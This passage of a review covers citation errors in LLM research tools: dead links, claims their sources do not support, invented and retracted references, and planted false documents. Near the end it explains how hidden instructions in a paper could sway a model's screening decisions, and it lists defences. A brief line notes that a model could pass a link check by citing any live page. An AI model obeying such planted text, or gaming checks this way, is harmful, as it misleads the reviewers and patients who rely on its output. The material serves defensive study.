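| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Rao and colleagues calculate that the tool cut the rate by a factor of 26 for GPT-5.1, 79 for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude, to under 1% for all three. These figures count only addresses the tool confirmed as broken. It returned "unknown" for 10% to 20% of the models' proposed addresses, often because a site blocked automated requests. In a separate sample of 600 unknown addresses, 11% were dead. If each model's share of dead addresses was similar here, the unknown addresses would add about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to the rates in the table.

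The tool helped much less with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, which called the tool but kept proposing addresses that it had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the addresses in the model's final answers were broken. Developers can avoid this by having a program remove flagged addresses instead of leaving that to the model. Even then, a model could pass the check by replacing a dead link with a link to any live page, even one that doesn't support the sentence.

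### Testing each claim against its source

In biomedicine, citations to real papers that do not support the text now seem to be a much larger problem than citations to invented papers. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from agents that were answering open biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% failed to resolve, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. For example, one agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly correct, and named the right trial, but gave the PubMed number of an eye study. Checking only that the cited paper existed would have missed this error. The 15.9% is a model judge's estimate, and a judge from another model family estimated 10.6%. No medical experts have checked either estimate.

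To check whether the cited sources support a text, a program first splits the text into claims it can test one at a time. For example, a sentence may report that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic variant develop disease from iron overload. The program turns this into one claim about men and one about women, because a source might support only one of them.

A citation checker compares each claim in the finished text with the passage cited for it. The checker may be a general language model or a smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Developers also need a tracing method, such as the one Hirsch and colleagues used, to find which part of a multi-agent pipeline introduced an unsupported claim.

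When a claim fails the check, the program can delete it, rewrite it or remove only the citation. Suppose a text says that drug X reduced deaths from all causes, but the source reports only deaths from heart disease. Rewriting the claim to match the source keeps the heart disease finding, which deletion would lose. Removing only the citation is the worst choice, because the false claim stays and readers have nothing to check it against. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that traces and corrects individual claims in medical answers.

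### VeriCite

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built claim checking into a retrieval system, so that the last draft uses only material that has passed a check:

1. The language model answers the question from five retrieved passages and cites them. An inference model compares each statement with all the passages it cites, taken together, and the program discards unsupported statements.
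2. The language model considers each passage separately and decides whether it is useful. If so, the model answers the question from that passage alone. The inference model checks these statements too, and the program labels each one it keeps with the passage's number.
3. The language model combines the statements from both steps, removes repetition and merges the citations.

The second step recovers evidence the first answer overlooked. It also means the program, not the language model, assigns the citation. However, the system does not check the final text, so an error the model makes while combining the statements would remain.

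The researchers tested VeriCite on 2,948 general questions with five open models from 2024. The table compares it with ordinary RAG.

| Model | Citation F1, RAG → VeriCite | Correctness, RAG → VeriCite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 → 56.4 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 → 57.2 | 23.2 → 23.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 43.8 → 49.7 | 27.8 → 28.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.2 → 59.0 | 27.0 → 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47.2 → 57.6 | 30.6 → 30.6 |

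The match between statements and their cited sources improved by 6 to 12 points, while the correctness of the answers barely changed. When Qian and colleagues removed the inference model from the Llama 3 8B version, citation F1 on one set of questions fell from 77.7 to 68.9, and correctness again stayed the same.

A separate checker also worked better than self-checking, which OpenScholar relies on. On 200 questions, citation F1 was 80.1 with the inference model and 73.0 when Llama checked its own statements. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, reached 79.2 as the checker.

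VeriCite's gains may be somewhat inflated. Automatic citation scores, like VeriCite's checker, tend to rely on inference models, and if both make the same error on a passage, it counts as a success. In a test on scientific papers, Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, filtered passages before a model wrote its answer and removed unsupported citations afterwards. The share of claims that the cited documents supported rose only from 74.1% to 75.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 47 questions. The answers also became less relevant, partly because the system declined to answer more often.

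### How often real sources fail to support the text

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical citations, to check seven models on 800 questions. Even GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The test is fairly lenient. According to the 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, it counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model attached that source to a different sentence.

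Tests of newer models still find many unsupported claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models act as deep research agents on 130 questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the text. These are five of the results:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the facts |
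|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When GPT-5.4 links a claim to a page on the right topic, the claim is still unsound about half the time, so a reader who checks only the link and the topic could easily be misled.

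More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models became overloaded with information. The scoring program may also contribute to the drop, because when a passage has a citation only at the end, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. A model that has read more may write longer passages that combine several sources, and these would score badly even if each citation supported the sentence next to it.

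Support rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of the same questions, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The two benchmarks tested different models and matched claims to citations in different ways. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

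### When the checker is wrong

These support rates come mainly from model judges, which also make mistakes. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources. The doctors agreed with one another less often on average, so some disagreement is unavoidable. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on a harder set, in which only 18.4% of citations supported the facts in the text. F1 on factual support ranged from 0.649 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence intervals overlapped too much for any judge to be clearly the best.

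A small checker can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) trained one on 80% of a set of 1,213 pairs of scientific claims and abstracts. It had a macro-F1 of 0.88 on held-out pairs from the same set, but an F1 of only 0.44 on health claims about COVID-19. Training on 90% of the set raised the COVID-19 score by just 4 points. A review team should therefore test a checker on claims from its own field.

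As in screening, the share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common real errors are. Suppose a checker passes 90% of supported claims and catches 80% of unsupported ones. In a report with 1,000 claims, 800 of them supported, it flags 80 supported claims and 160 unsupported ones, and misses 40 unsupported claims. If a better model writes a report of the same length with 950 supported claims, the same checker flags 95 supported claims and 40 unsupported ones, so 70% of its flags are false alarms. Automatically deleting every flagged claim in that report would remove more supported claims than unsupported ones.

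### Sources the checker cannot read

If a paper is behind a paywall, the checker may see only the abstract or a login page. Rao and colleagues describe MisCiteBench, a benchmark of 6,350 known miscitations. Checking was nearly perfect for accessible papers but only 66% to 80% accurate for paywalled ones. Truncating a long source can have the same effect. Onweller and colleagues gave their judge of topical relevance only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which in a typical medical paper would end well before the results.

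A checker should not treat missing text as evidence against a claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, has a separate verdict for insufficient material, and its judge is instructed not to count failure to obtain a source as contradiction. The judge also decides separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. It can therefore record that a claim is true but has the wrong citation, as in the vaccine example, in which case the citation can be replaced without changing the sentence.

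Paywalls matter less for the included studies in a systematic review, because the team already needs their full texts for data extraction and can give the checker those files instead of web addresses. Paywalls are still a problem for background claims, which often cite papers that nobody on the team has opened.

### Citations added to finished sentences

A model may write a sentence from memory and then look for a paper to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that up to 57% of citations in RAG answers were "post-rationalized" in this way. Michaels and Johnson saw a similar pattern when they gave two leading models ten papers per question. The organisers had marked every document that Claude Opus 4.7 cited as relevant, but those documents supported only 52.8% of its claims. For GPT-5.5, 90.4% of the cited documents were marked as relevant, and the cited documents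 supported 41.7% of its claims. Michaels and Johnson conclude that both models answered largely from memory, but they relied on a single model as judge and had not tested it against human verdicts.

Citations added after the text is written can be as accurate as those written with it. In another comparison that Rao and colleagues cite, people found hallucinations in 37% of citations added afterwards and 41% of those that models wrote along with the text. For a simple fact, such as a drug's approval date, a later citation that supports the sentence may be good enough.

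In evidence synthesis, however, attaching citations to text that is already written can hide contrary results, as can searching with a model's draft answer. Suppose only three of ten trials found that drug X reduced deaths. If a program attaches one of those three to the sentence "Drug X prevents deaths", the citation passes both checks, but the sentence misrepresents the evidence. To prevent this, the team should write its conclusions from the table of all included studies and check each one against the pooled result rather than a single paper.

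## False, retracted and planted material in the retrieved evidence

A citation check compares a sentence with its source but doesn't test whether the source is true. Suppose the investigators invented the data in the trial of drug X. If a model repeats their paper's claim that "Drug X cut deaths by 20%", the sentence gets full marks for citation precision and recall, but it is false. A roughly true claim can also have the wrong citation, as in the earlier vaccine example.

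A system that follows its sources closely will also repeat their errors, as the models in *MedMeta* did when given negated abstracts. A retrieval system therefore depends on the quality of its collection. Falsehoods can enter a collection because authors cite works that do not exist, retracted papers stay in circulation, or someone plants a false document.

### Invented references in published papers

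Three audits from 2026 measured how many invented references have reached the literature. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues checked biomedical papers for a research letter in *The Lancet* (described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered preprints and journal articles. Xu, Qiu and colleagues ran their CiteVerifier program on conference papers.

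| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Xu, Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, from 2020 onwards | 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, 2020 to 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 111 million | 2.2 million |
| Result | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers | About 146,932 invented references in 2025 | 739 invalid references in 604 papers |
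| Known error | 9% of detections wrong, misses not measured | No verdict on single references | 51% of flags were valid references, which people removed by hand |

The *Lancet* audit found that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 at the start of 2026. The audit's program looked up each reference's DOI or PubMed number and compared the record with the citation. If they did not match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. At the reported error rate, about 360 of the 4,046 references counted as fabricated may be real. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers did not estimate how many fabrications the program missed. They also left out references without an identifier, which may include many of the invented ones.

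Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked did not exist.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the cited titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used GPT-4o-mini to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and then tried Google Scholar. Because some real references also fail to match, they subtracted the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT's release. In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science) and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The total for 2025 assumes that these trends continued to the end of the year. The method cannot identify which references a language model invented, but on arXiv the rate was higher in fields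 where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

These two audits give very different rates for PubMed Central. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper on average, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated, a twentieth of the estimate by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. The *Lancet* method could detect an invented reference only if it had an identifier, while the other method also counts as invented any new kind of real reference that the databases do not cover. The true rate is probably between the two.

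The share of the conference papers with an invalid reference was between 0.76% and 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so people must have made many of the earlier errors without it. Of the 739 invalid references, 136 are to real papers but have wrong details. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and Xu, Qiu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, gave the same wrong title.

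### How an invented reference spreads

Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. In a survey by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the *Lancet* audit, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

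An invented reference can then get an entry in Google Scholar, which lists works that other papers cite even if it has no copy of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their program for detecting invented references accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it could miss an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

A RAG system can retrieve a passage that cites a nonexistent paper. Suppose a review states that drug X is safe in pregnancy and cites an invented trial as support. The system may repeat the claim and cite the review. A check that the review exists and makes the claim would not reveal that the trial was invented. The University of Eastern Finland reports that fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care.

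Developers also train models on open-access papers, so a later model could learn an invented reference as if it were real. A reference that several authors copy would be easier to learn than one that appears once. Both research teams warn of this feedback loop, but their audits do not test whether newer models reproduce particular invented references from those papers.

### Retracted papers in memory and search results

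When a journal retracts a paper, copies and citations of it remain. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the 2025 report of the VITALITY study, identified 847 systematic reviews that had pooled retracted trials, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without those trials. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, removing the trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the affected meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Both figures are more than twice those that Xu, Yu and colleagues found when they corrected extraction errors in reviews of adverse events. Only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

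Without retrieval, models rarely mention retractions. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed articles, most of them retracted, and asked it to rate the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

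A model asked only to rate an article's quality could leave out a retraction that it would identify if asked. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models without web access directly whether articles had been retracted. The 161 articles were all well known, and their journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when the models were right, their detailed explanations were usually wrong.

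The prompt may have lowered these figures, because it instructed the models to answer from the title and abstract. Many responded that the text showed no sign of a retraction, as if they had used nothing else. Relying on that text alone would also help explain why they made just 28 false claims of retraction in nearly 49,000 answers about the titles and abstracts of sound articles.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which false alarms were much more common. In 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. Another 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted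 papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of the other researchers' papers, which suggests that they relied partly on Boldt's reputation.

Tools with web search could check whether a paper had been retracted, but many did not do so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. Ten of the articles were among the most cited, and five were recent. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article. They also asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

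| Tool | Articles with all five answers right, of 15 | Articles that appeared without a warning in the overview or list, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools designed for research did worst. A tool could do well in the last column by not finding the retracted article. Fifteen articles are too few to rank tools with similar scores, and the free versions from mid-2025 are out of date.

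Being better at finding the right paper can make a model rely more on retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each drawn from a retracted article on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o was best at identifying the article behind a question, but it also relied on retracted work most often, in 74 answers, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek.

How a tool handles one retracted paper is a poor guide to how it handles others. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay asked several academic search tools about a widely publicised retracted paper on mentorship. Ai2's Scholar QA flagged the retraction, while SciSpace and Undermind summarised the paper without a warning. But MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that, in a test of 21 retracted papers, Scholar QA cited 17 without a warning.

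### Planted documents and hidden text

If a system searches pages that anyone can publish, a person can change its answers without access to the model. In early 2024, a research team posted two blog articles and two preprints about bixonimania, a disease the team had invented. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots described the disease as real, even though the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers then cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. The case shows that a planted medical paper can mislead both models and people, but not how often this happens.

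*DRNOISE* (2026) measures the effect of a single false document on agents that search a fixed collection. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent must combine several business records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right company. In the second condition, the researchers left these records in place and added an ordinary-looking trade article that named the wrong company.

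| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Gave the planted answer to tasks it had solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The agents often retrieved true records but accepted the false article without checking it against them. When they gave the planted answer, they had also tended to search less. In a simplified model of this behaviour, an agent needs *m* more steps to refute the false claim and has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. The chance that it gives the planted answer is then

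1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A larger search budget does not help an agent that has already stopped searching. Prompting the agents to verify claims reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

The tasks are deliberately hard, because the false trade article states its answer directly and no true record does. A question about a single trial would be easier, since the trial's paper reports the result. But no individual trial paper reports a pooled effect, so a press release with a false pooled figure could also be the only retrieved record that answers the question directly.

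A planted document can also contain instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A paper may include text that a person cannot see on the page but that software extracts and places in the prompt. The model receives the developer's instructions and the paper as one sequence of tokens, so a hidden instruction to judge the paper favourably could change a screening decision or a risk-of-bias rating. The false documents in *DRNOISE* contained no such instructions, so its results do not measure this risk. Published tests of hidden text, or of planted papers in medical collections, may exist, but none of the studies described here reports a measured rate for either.

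### Defences

Adding retraction data to a search tool is the fix with the clearest evidence in its favour. In a test that MIT Technology Review reported, the search tool Consensus at first cited 18 of 21 retracted papers. After the company added data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, it cited five. This was a small before-and-after comparison, but the drop is large.

Retraction databases don't list false papers that nobody has exposed yet, and a search can also miss papers that have been retracted. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues found that a retraction notice may have a different DOI from the article, so a search for the article's DOI can miss it. In their sample, 26 articles had been retracted and replaced, in which case a team should look for the corrected version. A program that removes retracted trials will leave in place the reviews that pooled them, so a team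 that relies on an older review needs to check its trials.

Software that checks reference lists can catch some contaminated papers, but it produces many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones.

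Restricting a system to peer-reviewed literature would have kept out the bixonimania blog posts and preprints, but not the *Cureus* paper that cited them. All the papers in the *Lancet* audit came from PubMed Central, a respected medical archive. Choosing journals by standing helps only at the extremes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found the lowest rates of invented references in the top tenth of journals by impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between. A narrow collection does not solve the problem of retractions either. In a preprint, Labenbacher and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, which covers only medical literature, handled 2 of 13 retracted articles correctly on all five questions.

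Risk-of-bias appraisal before synthesis can expose a badly designed trial, but it relies largely on what the paper reports, and someone who invents a trial can also invent a sound method of randomisation. otto-SR's high agreement with reference ratings is therefore not evidence that it would detect fraud. Simply asking a model to find serious flaws does not solve this problem. When Thelwall asked the three open models whether full papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal, and GPT-OSS for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Flagging nearly every paper, as Gemma 3 did, does not help a reviewer decide which ones to exclude. The studies above do not test whether appraisal by people keeps false trials out of a synthesis.

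Comparing independent studies can reveal a false result that looks sound on its own. Suppose four trials each found that drug X lowers blood pressure by 1 mm Hg, with a standard error of 1, so each has a weight of 1. A fifth trial, with invented data, reports a reduction of 9 mm Hg with a standard error of 0.5, which gives it a weight of 4. The pooled reduction is

(4 × 1 + 4 × 9) / (4 + 4) = 5 mm Hg

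Without the fifth trial, the result is 1 mm Hg. Recalculating it with each trial left out in turn would show that the conclusion depends on one study.

This works only if the other studies are honestly reported and independent. Boldt had at least 50 retracted papers, and papers by one dishonest author could easily agree with one another. A team should therefore also try leaving out all trials by the same investigators at once. It should not rely on an agent to make the comparison unprompted, since the agents in *DRNOISE* chose the planted answer even though they had two consistent chains of true records available.

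Treating retrieved text only as data is a defence against hidden instructions. A developer can mark where each document begins and ends, tell the model never to follow instructions in the documents, and remove text that is not visible on the page. The program can also limit what the model may do after reading a document, so that a call which extracts data can fill in a table but cannot change the eligibility criteria. None of the studies above measures how well these steps work, and a model may still fail to keep the documents separate from its instructions. Even if it succeeds, it can copy a false number planted in a paper into the table, because the number is data rather than an instruction.
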